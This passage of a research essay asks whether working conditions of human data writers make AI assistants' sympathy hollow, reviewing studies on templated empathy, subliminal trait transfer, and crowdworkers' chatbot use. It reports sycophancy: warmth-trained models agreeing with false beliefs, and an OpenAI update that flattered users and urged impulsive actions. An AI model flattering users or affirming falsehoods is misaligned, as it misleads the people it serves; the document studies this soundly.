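Models may also pass on traits that no reader could see in the text. In the original experiments on subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025), a student model picked up a teacher model's favorite animal from number sequences the teacher had generated, provided the two shared a base model.

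*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats that condition, but newer experiments have weakened it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in particular ways and counted the runs in which a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
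|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer thus does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is far weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found it much weaker between different models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), recent work suggests that traits can transfer between different models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as an assistant's training prompts do.

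Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only when training a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), and not when training the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training but 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though the model was very small.

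Developers often come close to meeting the original condition of a shared base model. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and took synthetic data from its latest versions each time, so teacher and student would often have shared a base model. Filters for particular phrases would not catch a trait passed on this way. But in the experiments, researchers had deliberately implanted strong preferences, and nobody has shown that a slight flatness of tone can spread through unrelated data, though a model can pick up a stock condolence by simply imitating examples that contain it.

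### Chatbot text from human writers

Some of the writing that developers buy as human may also come from chatbots. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarizing task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated from keystrokes and an AI-text detector that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They noted that workers had a financial incentive to use one, since it let them finish more tasks.

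A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated chatbot use at about 30% when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

Both estimates are three years old and concern summary writing, which is easy to hand to a chatbot. No comparable figure is known for demonstration writers. Employees of data companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to screen out AI text. The experience of a retail expert he interviewed suggests that tight deadlines encourage workers to paste in AI text, but no known study has tested this by varying deadlines.

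A chatbot is especially useful to someone working under a display rule. The contractor on his thirtieth reply could get a warm, correct condolence in seconds without having to feel or fake sympathy, and it would probably pass review. The follow-up found that answers written with AI help were high in quality but similar to one another, and a reviewer who reads one reply at a time would not notice the similarity.

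If many contractors on a project used the same chatbot, its phrases would recur across their work, and averaging over many writers wouldn't remove them. Poor conditions would then make the data more like a model's writing than a tired person's. The two are hard to tell apart in the finished text, since Hsu and colleagues' fatigue score was higher for AI-written notes than for physicians' own. To find out why a rushed project's replies were predictable, a developer would need records of how people wrote them, such as keystrokes and pasted text.

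## Hollow warmth in trained assistants and its possible causes

Suppose two assistants answer the grieving traveler, whose father died on Sunday and whose airline refuses to move her flight. The first writes:

> I'm so sorry for your loss. Your frustration is completely understandable, and I'm here for you. Airlines always make exceptions after a bereavement, so call again and I'm sure they'll sort it out.

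The second writes:

> I'm sorry about your father. You shouldn't have to fight an airline in the same week. Some airlines will change a ticket after a death in the family, but I don't know whether yours will. Since you've had enough of machines, you could phone them and ask for a supervisor.

Both replies are warm, but the first is hollow in three ways. It uses wording that would recur in replies to many other users, mentions almost nothing particular to this user, and comforts her with a promise that may be false. These properties can occur separately. For example, a reply can open with a stock condolence and then give accurate advice, or be full of personal detail and still flatter or mislead.

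Each property needs its own measure, and none of these measures can identify the cause of the hollowness. To measure sameness, researchers can collect replies to many users and count how many share a phrase or a structure. To test for reference to particulars, they could show a reader one reply alongside messages from ten bereaved users and ask which message it answers. A reader who can only guess will be right 10% of the time. Researchers can measure any loss of accuracy by comparing a model's error rates on the same questions before and after someone has made it warmer.

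### Replies built to one pattern

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of sameness. In its first study, three models and 27 people with a background in psychology replied to Reddit posts from people seeking support. Annotators marked the phrases in each reply that used any of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the user or giving advice.

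The researchers then looked for a common order. Their template starts with an optional expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry", followed by paraphrase and validation, and then alternates advice and information with further reassurance. In a second study, they applied the template to newer models' replies to 1,000 posts and to Reddit users' highly rated comments on those posts.

| Who replied | Replies that fit the template |
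|---|---|
| *First study* | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.1% |
| People with a psychology background | 40.3% |
| *Second study* | |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% |
| Reddit users | 6.4% |

The researchers had fitted the template to the first study's replies, so the second study is a fairer test of how widely the template applies to models. The gap between models and Reddit users is less informative, because about 68% of the Reddit comments described the writer's own experience, a tactic the template doesn't include. The first study's models never used this tactic, and an assistant would be lying if it claimed, for example, to have lost its own father.

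The template describes the order of tactics, so two replies can fit it without sharing a sentence, but wording can repeat too. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that gpt-4o-mini often answered people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm with some version of "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way". It then said it couldn't provide the help they needed and usually suggested a professional. A uniform refusal on such a dangerous subject looks more like a product of safety policy than of tired writers, though the study did not trace its origin.

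The models in the template study came from three companies, and Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that differences in training had little effect on the pattern. Strain among one company's contractors could not alone explain a pattern found at all three. For strain to be the cause, either contractors at all three companies would have to work under similar conditions, or the models would have to learn the pattern from one another's output, which is possible because developers reuse AI-written data.

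### Whether the replies refer to the user

Assistants respond to the user's particulars more often than the idea of hollow warmth suggests. In the first template study, the models paraphrased something the user had said in 97% to 100% of their replies, compared with 91% for people. In the second, the models did so in 95% to 99.8% of replies. Assistants therefore rarely ignore the user's particulars altogether, at least when replying to a single long post.

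An assistant can repeat a detail without responding to it. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 29 young adults in Korea talk with GPT-4o about 33 increasingly personal questions. Participants complained that it validated whatever they said. One said it picked out keywords and returned "generic, surface-level empathy statements". Each reply contained a reasonable acknowledgment, so the problem became apparent only over several exchanges. Participants still felt closer to the chatbot at each stage of the conversation.

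The researchers then had GPT-4o criticize and rewrite each draft before sending it, so that it would sound more natural and sympathize less indiscriminately. Among 53 new participants, complaints about hollowness were less prominent, but many found the chatbot too positive. Among participants whose personality matched its persona, 10 of 16 reported this, compared with 1 of 13 in the first study. Phrases expressing agreement had become 72% more frequent. The cause of the shift is uncertain because the rewriting instructions changed several things at once and the two groups were different people, but a more natural tone evidently doesn't guarantee a better response to the person.

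Existing scales can miss the difference between hollow and well-judged empathy. Hong and colleagues applied the empathy measure from the 2020 TalkLife study to conversations with 29 participants from their second study. The measure did not distinguish the 20 who had found the chatbot's empathy hollow or excessive from the 9 who had found it well judged, although a sample this small could hide a modest difference.

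The rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores emotional validation from 1 to 4. A brief sympathetic phrase earns 1, and a reply that legitimizes an emotion the user has named earns 3. Only a 4 requires attention to feelings the user hasn't stated. The first reply to the traveler calls her frustration "completely understandable", so it would probably earn a 3. The second reply names no emotion, so it might score lower even though it responds to more of what she wrote. A validation score is therefore a poor substitute for the matching test.

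### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

The third property has the best experimental evidence. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. Then they trained five models, all released in 2024, on the rewritten replies.

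The original and warm versions of each model answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

| What the user's message contained | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
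|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points makes the effect sound larger than the average for plain questions. But the original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so 7 more wrong answers in every 100 is a considerable loss.

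To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on versions of the same replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported around 90%, before the researchers added GPT-4o to the comparison. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a small Llama model on one test.

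GPT-4o, rather than contractors, wrote the warm demonstrations in this experiment, so asking for warmth was enough to produce the third property without tired writers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with avoiding contradiction, because people often soften the truth to stay on good terms. Raters who reward warmth over correctness could strengthen the association. Neither explanation requires the people involved to be under strain.

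### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

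OpenAI knew before the release that a few expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy specifically. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

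This episode shows how quickly an assistant's manner can change for reasons unrelated to the people who write its demonstrations. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible. It doesn't measure how much each change contributed or identify the source of the main reward signal. If that signal came partly from paid raters, they may have been restraining the flattery that users were rewarding, but that is conjecture.

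### Empathy that people like until they know its source

People who read a single AI reply usually don't find it hollow. In the first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues' human raters gave the models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite two reviews of earlier work. AI replies scored higher in all 19 comparisons in one review and in 13 of 15 studies in the other. The first review's average effect was 0.54 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

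People rate a reply lower when they are told it came from an AI, regardless of who wrote it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026) likewise notes that people feel less heard by a reply labeled as AI than by a comparable one labeled as human. In service encounters, customers rated employees lower when they detected faking. An AI label can have a similar effect without any change in the text.

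Both results complicate the use of ratings to measure hollow warmth. If raters know the source, their scores partly reflect what they think of AI, and if they don't, they are judging under conditions that users of an assistant never experience. Raters who read a reply in isolation also can't tell whether a thousand other people received nearly the same one.

*Practicing with language models* also tested how well people convey empathy. In 2,904 conversations, 968 participants tried to support a language model that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. This is the reverse of surface acting, so flat text is weak evidence that its writer was indifferent. Personalized coaching from a language model helped participants express empathy better without making their replies more alike.

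Some of the models' warmth also differs from how people with relevant training write. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used a word-counting program to score the emotional tone of replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment, with higher scores meaning a more positive tone. The models' replies averaged 76.7, compared with 26.7 for mental health professionals' and 25.6 for lay people's. Positive wording is not necessarily hollow, but these models were evidently not just reproducing how professionals respond to such messages. Their cheerful tone also doesn't match the flatter text associated with strain.

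### What models choose when offered deep acting

Saim and Jiang applied the vocabulary of emotional labor directly to models. They took 500 short descriptions of emotional events and had GPT-5.4 add another person to each scene and write three possible responses: surface acting, deep acting and openly expressing the emotion. Five models then chose among the responses while playing each of 50 film and television characters.

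The researchers described the characters to the models with either personality ratings from the public or answers the models gave in character. The models chose deep acting most often in eight of the ten combinations of model and description, about 39% to 61% of the time. Surface acting was usually the least common choice. In a smaller test on 50 scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose deep acting 68% of the time and surface acting 10% when it had no character to play. Giving it only a character's name and the work the character came from raised surface acting to 29.5%.

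The models were choosing how a person in a story should behave, so their choices don't show that assistants' own warmth is mostly sincere or that it resembles deep acting. In one scenario, the narrator is afraid of a workplace bully while a newer colleague watches. In the surface-acting response, he laughs, but his hands shake. In the deep-acting response, he reminds himself that bullies' words are about their own problems, slows his breathing and answers evenly. The instructions for writing the options required every surface-acting response to let some of the hidden feeling show, so any model that chose surface acting had to choose an imperfect performance. The models may have chosen deep acting simply because it looked like the most mature response.

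Saim and Jiang suggest that models avoid surface acting because the text they learned from treats suppressing one's emotions as undesirable. But a model can recognize the approved response without writing that way, just as a waiter may know which answer his manager wants on a questionnaire and still fake his smiles. An assistant writing a condolence doesn't choose from three finished options, and the text may look the same whichever strategy a person would have used to write it. To learn about a model's own writing, researchers would have to analyze replies that it composed.

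### Rival causes and what they predict

Strained writers are one possible source of hollow warmth among several. The alternatives make predictions that writers' strain does not.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Prescribed tone | Warmth changes when the instructions change, even if the writers stay the same or there are none |
| Deliberate product design | Products built on the same model differ in warmth according to their purpose |
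| Users' approval | Agreement and flattery increase after users' ratings enter the training |
| Customer-service text in pretraining | Stock phrases appear before post-training, when a base model plays an assistant |
| Training that narrows variety | Replies become alike on every subject, including subjects with no emotional content |

Experimental evidence directly supports prescribed tone as a possible cause of hollow warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three original models a system prompt asking for warmth. Accuracy often fell, though by less and not as consistently as after warmth training. Because the models had no further training, writers' working conditions can't explain the drop.

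Some product design choices are publicly documented. The same researchers note that Replika and Character.ai design their services for friendship and romantic intimacy. OpenAI's withdrawn update also included adjustments meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality, so that episode involved design as well as users' approval. Design and approval can be hard to separate, since a company may design for warmth because users reward it. The excessive agreement that OpenAI described fits users' approval better than it fits fatigue, because a tired writer would have little reason to add praise.

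The evidence about pretraining text is harder to interpret. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 already produced stock warmth, but its training data probably included text by or about older chatbots. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) makes a comparable argument about a different mannerism, in which a writer rejects one description and replaces it with a more emphatic one. It cites copywriting and motivational posts in web text, where the figure is associated with engagement, as a possible source, and human feedback as the probable decisive cause. But the paper compares only finished models with human writing, and it acknowledges that its measurements can't settle the cause. Attributing an assistant's condolences to customer-service emails in the pretraining text would also require a comparison with base models.

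Narrowing could explain why comforting replies sound alike, but not why they sound warm. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite studies that found repeated phrases, sentence structures and ways of organizing text in model output on subjects other than emotional support. If comforting replies are no more uniform than a model's other writing, their uniformity doesn't need a cause specific to emotional work.

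These causes can also combine with strain. For instance, if tired writers made a stock condolence the most frequent opening, narrowing could make it nearly universal. Evidence for another cause therefore makes strain less necessary as an explanation but doesn't rule out that strain contributed.

### The case of "delve"

The best-studied claim that a workforce influenced models' language concerns the word "delve". After ChatGPT's release, "delve" and other words such as "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested a link with the outsourcing of AI training work to Africa. On this account, such words are more common in the English of the people who evaluate models' replies, for instance in Nigeria, and models learned them from those people's feedback.

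This claim is about dialect and would hold for a well-paid Nigerian rater with no deadline, so even clear confirmation would not show that poor working conditions affect a model. The case is still a useful comparison because a single word is much easier to count than hollowness.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become more common in abstracts without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than scientists did. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different varieties of the language, and found no variety that used them especially often. This counts against the dialect explanation but isn't conclusive, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, so a rare word may appear just a few times.

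The researchers also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers had to discard many responses because of poor attention, and they considered the experiment inconclusive.

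In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked more closely at training from human feedback. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts: the base model and one that had gone through post-training, including training on preferences. The post-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. The exact ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, but of the 814 words the post-trained version used significantly more often, 813 were also more common than in the human-written originals.

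The researchers then tested whether raters liked such words. They asked 400 people, about 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length. Participants preferred the version with more of the words that post-training had made more common, by 52.4% to 47.6%. In the idealized calculation used earlier for raters' strain, with the penalty weight of 0.1 that Meta reported for Llama 3, a preference of this size would multiply the odds of the favored version by about 2.6. Slight preferences among raters could therefore become a visible habit, though a factor of 2.6 is far short of an 84-fold increase.

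The experiment still doesn't show that "delve" came from African raters. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing that word because it had become notorious. They also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so the preference they found may be common among English speakers everywhere. Participants preferred abstracts containing "nuanced", one of the words that had increased most, in only 46.6% of comparisons.

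In both papers, Juzek and Ward suggest working conditions as another possible explanation: hurried raters might treat certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to check than content. They could not test this properly because it would have been unethical to reproduce the stress and low pay of some rating jobs. Their participants earned an average of $15 an hour. To get reliable data, they also excluded the people who most resembled hurried raters. In the second study, they removed nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast.

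Researchers studying "delve" had a word they could count, large public collections of text from before and after ChatGPT, and a model available with and without post-training. They still have not established whether the raters' dialect, age, haste or something else was responsible for the word's overuse. Testing whether writers' strain makes an assistant's sympathy hollow involves the same difficulties, and there is no single word to count.

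## How the link could be tested and what better conditions might change

To find out whether writers' strain affects an assistant, researchers would have to control the writers' working conditions and then study models trained on their writing. They could hire writers and randomly assign each one a normal or heavy quota. Within each group, they would require a random half to sound warm in every reply and let the other half choose their own tone.

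### A ten-day trial

Writers on the normal quota might produce 30 replies in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes, and writers on the heavy quota might produce 60. Everyone would earn the same wage per recorded hour, so that the heavy quota wouldn't also bring a raise or a pay cut. All the writers would answer the same 300 prompts over ten days, in random order. The heavy-quota writers would also answer another 300, which the researchers would leave out of the analysis.

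Replies would have to be 80 to 120 words long, because differences in length in the training data can look like differences in character in the trained model. Tired people may write less, and the limit would hide this possible effect of strain, so writers could answer a few extra prompts at any length they chose.

A heavy quota tires writers and leaves them less time for each reply. To separate fatigue from haste, the researchers could ask all the writers to answer two more prompts after each shift with no time limit. If the heavy-quota writers were as attentive to the user in these replies as the other writers, haste would be the more likely cause of any difference during the shift. Brief daily questions about exhaustion would show whether the quota had strained anyone. The researchers would also have to block pasted text and record keystrokes, because a rushed writer has good reason to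 use a chatbot.

### Separating strain from the tone rule

The table gives invented results for the share of replies to distressed users that are generic, meaning a reader can't tell which user they answer.

| | Normal quota | Heavy quota |
|---|---|---|
| Free tone | 20% | 25% |
| Prescribed warmth | 50% | 70% |

A researcher who compared only a relaxed project without a tone rule and a rushed project with one would find a gap of 50 percentage points and might attribute all of it to the working conditions. Comparing all four groups shows that the tone rule adds 30 points even when writers have enough time, and that the heavy quota adds 5 when they can choose their tone. The other 15 points appear only when the tone rule and the heavy quota are combined. Research on surface acting would suggest a result like this, since stock condolences are most useful to tired writers when they are required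 to offer condolences.

### Counting writers, not replies

Forty writers producing 300 replies each would give the researchers 12,000 replies, but far less information than 12,000 independent replies would. Replies by one person resemble one another, and the researchers assigned people, not replies, to the conditions. If two replies by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the 12,000 replies provide about as much information as 388 independent ones.

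More replies from the same people would barely help. If each writer produced 600, the effective number would rise only from 388 to 394, and it could not pass 400 however many they wrote. Doubling the number of writers instead would raise it to 777.

Forty writers are probably too few. With 40, a comparison of the two quotas would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, but the overworked physicians' notes were only about 0.18 standard deviations more predictable than the others. Detecting a difference that small would take about 100 writers, and paying each of them $25 an hour for 80 hours would cost $200,000. Detecting whether the tone rule changes the quota's effect by the same small amount would take about 400 writers.

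### From the replies to the models

With 100 writers, each of the four conditions would have 25. The researchers could split each condition's writers into five groups of five and train a separate copy of the same base model on each group's 1,500 replies. LIMA set a model's style with 1,000 examples, so 1,500 should be enough. Five models per condition would show how much the results vary with the particular writers and with chance in training. If each condition had only one model, two or three writers could make it generic.

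Every model would then answer new messages, some from distressed users and some on unrelated subjects. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each reply would try to pick out which of ten users the reply was meant for, and would check it for errors and false reassurance. The researchers could also use persona vectors to look for changes in character that the readers missed. Finally, all the models would get the same preference training, and the readers would score them again.

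| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Heavy-quota writers are more exhausted, but their replies are no more generic | Strain of this kind doesn't reach the text |
| Their replies are more generic, but the models don't differ | Training doesn't pass the trace on |
| The models differ at first, but not after preference training | Later training removes the trace |
| The tone rule makes models more generic, and the quota doesn't | The instruction is responsible, not strain |
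| Heavy-quota models are more generic even on unfamiliar subjects, and remain so after preference training | Strain can affect the persona |

A null result would be informative only if the estimate were precise. In the writers' text, a difference near zero among 100 writers would rule out effects larger than about 0.13 standard deviations, but not effects of longer or harsher strain, because ten busy days don't produce burnout.

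### Ethical limits on causing strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, and raters with and without clinical training in regulating emotions. They add that such studies need ethical review because they could retraumatize people. Juzek and Ward ruled out harsh conditions in their rating experiment for a similar reason. In a defensible trial, researchers would keep the heavy quota within the range contractors already face, tell applicants about it, and let them stop at any time with full pay. Such a trial would therefore test only mild strain.

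Researchers could study the effects of worse conditions by relieving strain instead of causing it. A company whose writers already have heavy quotas could lower them for a randomly chosen half, then for the rest two months later. The trial could last long enough for exhaustion to ease. But if the company assigned whole teams rather than individual writers, the team would become the unit of analysis, and few companies have enough teams for a precise result.

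### Volunteers, employees and a vendor's annotators

Three public datasets already contain replies by people who worked under different arrangements. The largest is OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote and rated. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. Of the 270 who answered a survey, over 95% were glad to have contributed, but the most active volunteers were the most likely to respond. Many found writing the assistant's replies the most enjoyable task, despite the effort it took.

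These volunteers still worked under rules and pressure. The guidelines called for polite, friendly and concise replies. Contributors earned points, with more for replies that other volunteers ranked highly, and competed on daily and weekly leaderboards. A small number of people wrote a large share of the data, so it reflects their habits more than the size of the workforce suggests.

The software company Databricks invited its employees to write prompts and replies in eight categories to train Dolly, and Wikipedia was the only web source they could use. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi acknowledges that this produced a biased sample, mostly male, with very few doctors or musicians.

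The No Robots dataset came from paid work through a vendor. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, told the vendor which mix of tasks it wanted and ruled out AI-written text, but did not hire the annotators itself. Its *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators" but leaves blank the section on who they were. In a Hugging Face discussion thread titled *non-commercial license*, one of the dataset's creators explains that the vendor asked to remain anonymous. Neither page gives the annotators' pay or hours.

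| | OpenAssistant | Dolly | No Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Over 13,500 volunteers | Close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries | A vendor's annotators, number unknown |
| Size | 161,443 messages, including 69,614 assistant replies | Over 15,000 prompts with replies | 10,000 examples |
| Content | Conversations in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish | Eight categories of request | 4,560 text-generation tasks; only 850 chats |
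| Reward | Points and rank | Not part of a writing job | Unknown |

A researcher could train the same base model on equal numbers of replies from each dataset and compare the warmth of the resulting models, but the comparison would provide little evidence about working conditions. The OpenAssistant model might sound friendlier because its writers' guidelines required friendliness. The Dolly model might sound drier because software employees were summarizing Wikipedia, and the No Robots model might write better because the vendor had hired better writers. Choosing similar prompts from each dataset would reduce the differences in topic but not in instructions or skill.

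Users told Kilcher and colleagues that OpenAssistant models sounded less robotic and more human than commercial ones, but this evidence is anecdotal, and the models also differed in size, base model and later training. In a closer comparison, the researchers trained one version of the Falcon model only on top-ranked volunteer conversations and another on a mixture that included other datasets. The volunteers-only version did better on a ranking of chat models and worse on a collection of OpenAI's tests. The choice of data mattered, but neither result measures warmth.

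Comparisons within OpenAssistant would be more useful. Its messages have timestamps, so a researcher with contributor IDs could check whether a volunteer's twentieth reply of an evening is more generic than their first. This would hold the person and the guidelines constant, but tired volunteers can stop, so those still writing late in the evening may be the most enthusiastic.

### Changing the work

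Writers with more time can reread the user's message and replace stock phrases. Higher pay doesn't provide that time by itself, though it may keep experienced writers and reduce the pressure to rush between tasks. The effect of pay is hard to study by comparing existing jobs. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), Zach Robertson, a Stanford doctoral student, said he earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions to test ChatGPT. That is far more than the reported pay for labeling graphic content, but the two jobs involve different tasks and require different people.

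Training may matter as much as time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of data workers said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A writer who doesn't know how to answer a bereaved user may fall back on a formula even with an hour to write the reply.

Outsourcing companies often can't slow the work on their own. They have to deliver high output on tight timelines or risk losing contracts, according to Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025). The AI developer could therefore have more influence over the pace than the outsourcing company that employs the writer. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair compensation and workplace safety and acts against those that break them. A developer could add a daily limit on replies to such rules.

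Breaks could help if replies get worse over a session, as they did when TalkLife members wrote ten in a row. The benefit would depend on how well writers recover, which that experiment didn't test. Rotation could backfire if workers carry strain from one task to the next. Moving someone from descriptions of violence to conversations about grief might relieve boredom but let the strain affect data that shapes the assistant's tone. Moving them to prompts about spreadsheets would be safer.

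If guidelines allowed a plain or reserved reply, writers would no longer have to feign sympathy, and fewer stock condolences would enter the data. A guideline could require writers to respond to something specific in the message but let them decide whether to express sympathy. For the grieving traveler, a writer might then offer one sentence about her father and clearly explain how to change the flight. Research on service work found that autonomy made surface acting less of a strain. However, if raters preferred warmer replies, training on their ratings could still make the model warmer again.

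**Psychological support.** Counseling is meant to relieve workers' distress and can't make up for a short deadline. Workers under a quota also can't use it unless they get paid time for it. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, includes a mental health program designed by Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator. Robertson's student group suggested telling workers what an assignment contains, letting them move to less toxic projects, and blurring graphic images. Blurring has no good equivalent for demonstration writers, because they have to read a message to answer it properly.

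### Changing the data

Developers could record how long each writer or rater had been working, when they took breaks and how much distressing material they had recently seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain how such records could help trace strain in preference labels. If raters carry over strain from other assignments, their choices should depend on their assignment history, possibly after a delay. If the prompts themselves cause the strain, choices should drift within a session as the share of distressing prompts rises. The hypothesis loses support if the drift disappears once researchers account for changes in topics, rubrics and model versions.

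Collecting these records can also add to the strain, and contractors who switch off their time trackers to meet targets make the logs inaccurate. Records for research would be more accurate if managers couldn't use them to set pay or dismiss people.

A developer could screen finished demonstrations for generic sympathy, or use persona vectors to flag replies that might teach an unwanted trait. One Hugging Face user tried to clean up Dolly by deleting every example with background text, applying a word filter and having an AI model judge the rest. The user reported that the AI judge "wasn't great at its job" and that some poor examples remained. Screening doesn't improve the writers' working conditions, and it makes them worse if writers have to redo rejected replies without pay.

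A developer could apply inoculation prompting to tone by adding the instruction writers were given to be warm to the training prompt. The No Robots dataset has an example of this format, in which the prompt describes Bunny, a chatbot that stutters and acts timid, and the replies stutter. A model trained on this example can learn to stutter when instructed to, rather than by default.

The user who cleaned up Dolly suggested doing the same for indifference, by pairing the remaining low-quality examples with a prompt telling the model that it is "a bored Databricks, Inc. employee" who has to answer questions lazily. The tip is untested, and the user was guessing that the writers were bored. Developers already have the tone rule in their guidelines, but they would need to know a writer's actual state to label replies by it. Labeling the tone rule could also work too well and leave the assistant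 cold whenever the instruction is absent.

### What data workers ask for

Workers' organizations propose remedies that partly overlap with these but have other purposes. Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association on February 13, 2025, and 339 people joined in the first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. AFP reports that the association wants a code of conduct with an employment contract that guarantees equitable pay, free association, breaks, and psychological support after exposure to harmful content. The association is drafting the code with Kenyan ministries. One of its leaders said in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that the data company CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts and better pay.

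In *Organizing Across Borders*, the association's president, Joan Kinyua, writes that meeting content moderators from Essen, Germany, encouraged the founders. The German workers had negotiated breaks from the screen and special eyewear to reduce strain. She also writes that the association learned from the launch that visibility doesn't automatically bring structural change.

Members of the association and other workers from Kenya and Germany went further in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. They want technology companies to employ them directly, which would stop vendors and clients from blaming each other. They also demand extra pay for nights, weekends and overtime, and access at any hour to independent clinicians, with support continuing after they leave the job. Ending confidentiality agreements, as they also demand, would help researchers too.

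These efforts are becoming international. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United in late November 2026. The network plans to offer training and support labor disputes over the next two years.

The case for these demands doesn't depend on any effect on AI models. A person who waits for tasks without pay, or reads about child abuse all day without help, has grounds for complaint even if the resulting data are flawless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise present data quality as a reason for decent conditions in addition to the ethical arguments.

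Better conditions might also leave an assistant's manner unchanged. If a well-paid, rested writer still has to open every reply with sympathy, and a reviewer still checks only that it is there, the demonstrations may sound as insincere as before. A developer concerned only with the model would do better to change that guideline first. It could also replace the writers with purchased AI-written examples. This would keep any new strain on writers from affecting the demonstrations, but the writers would lose their income.
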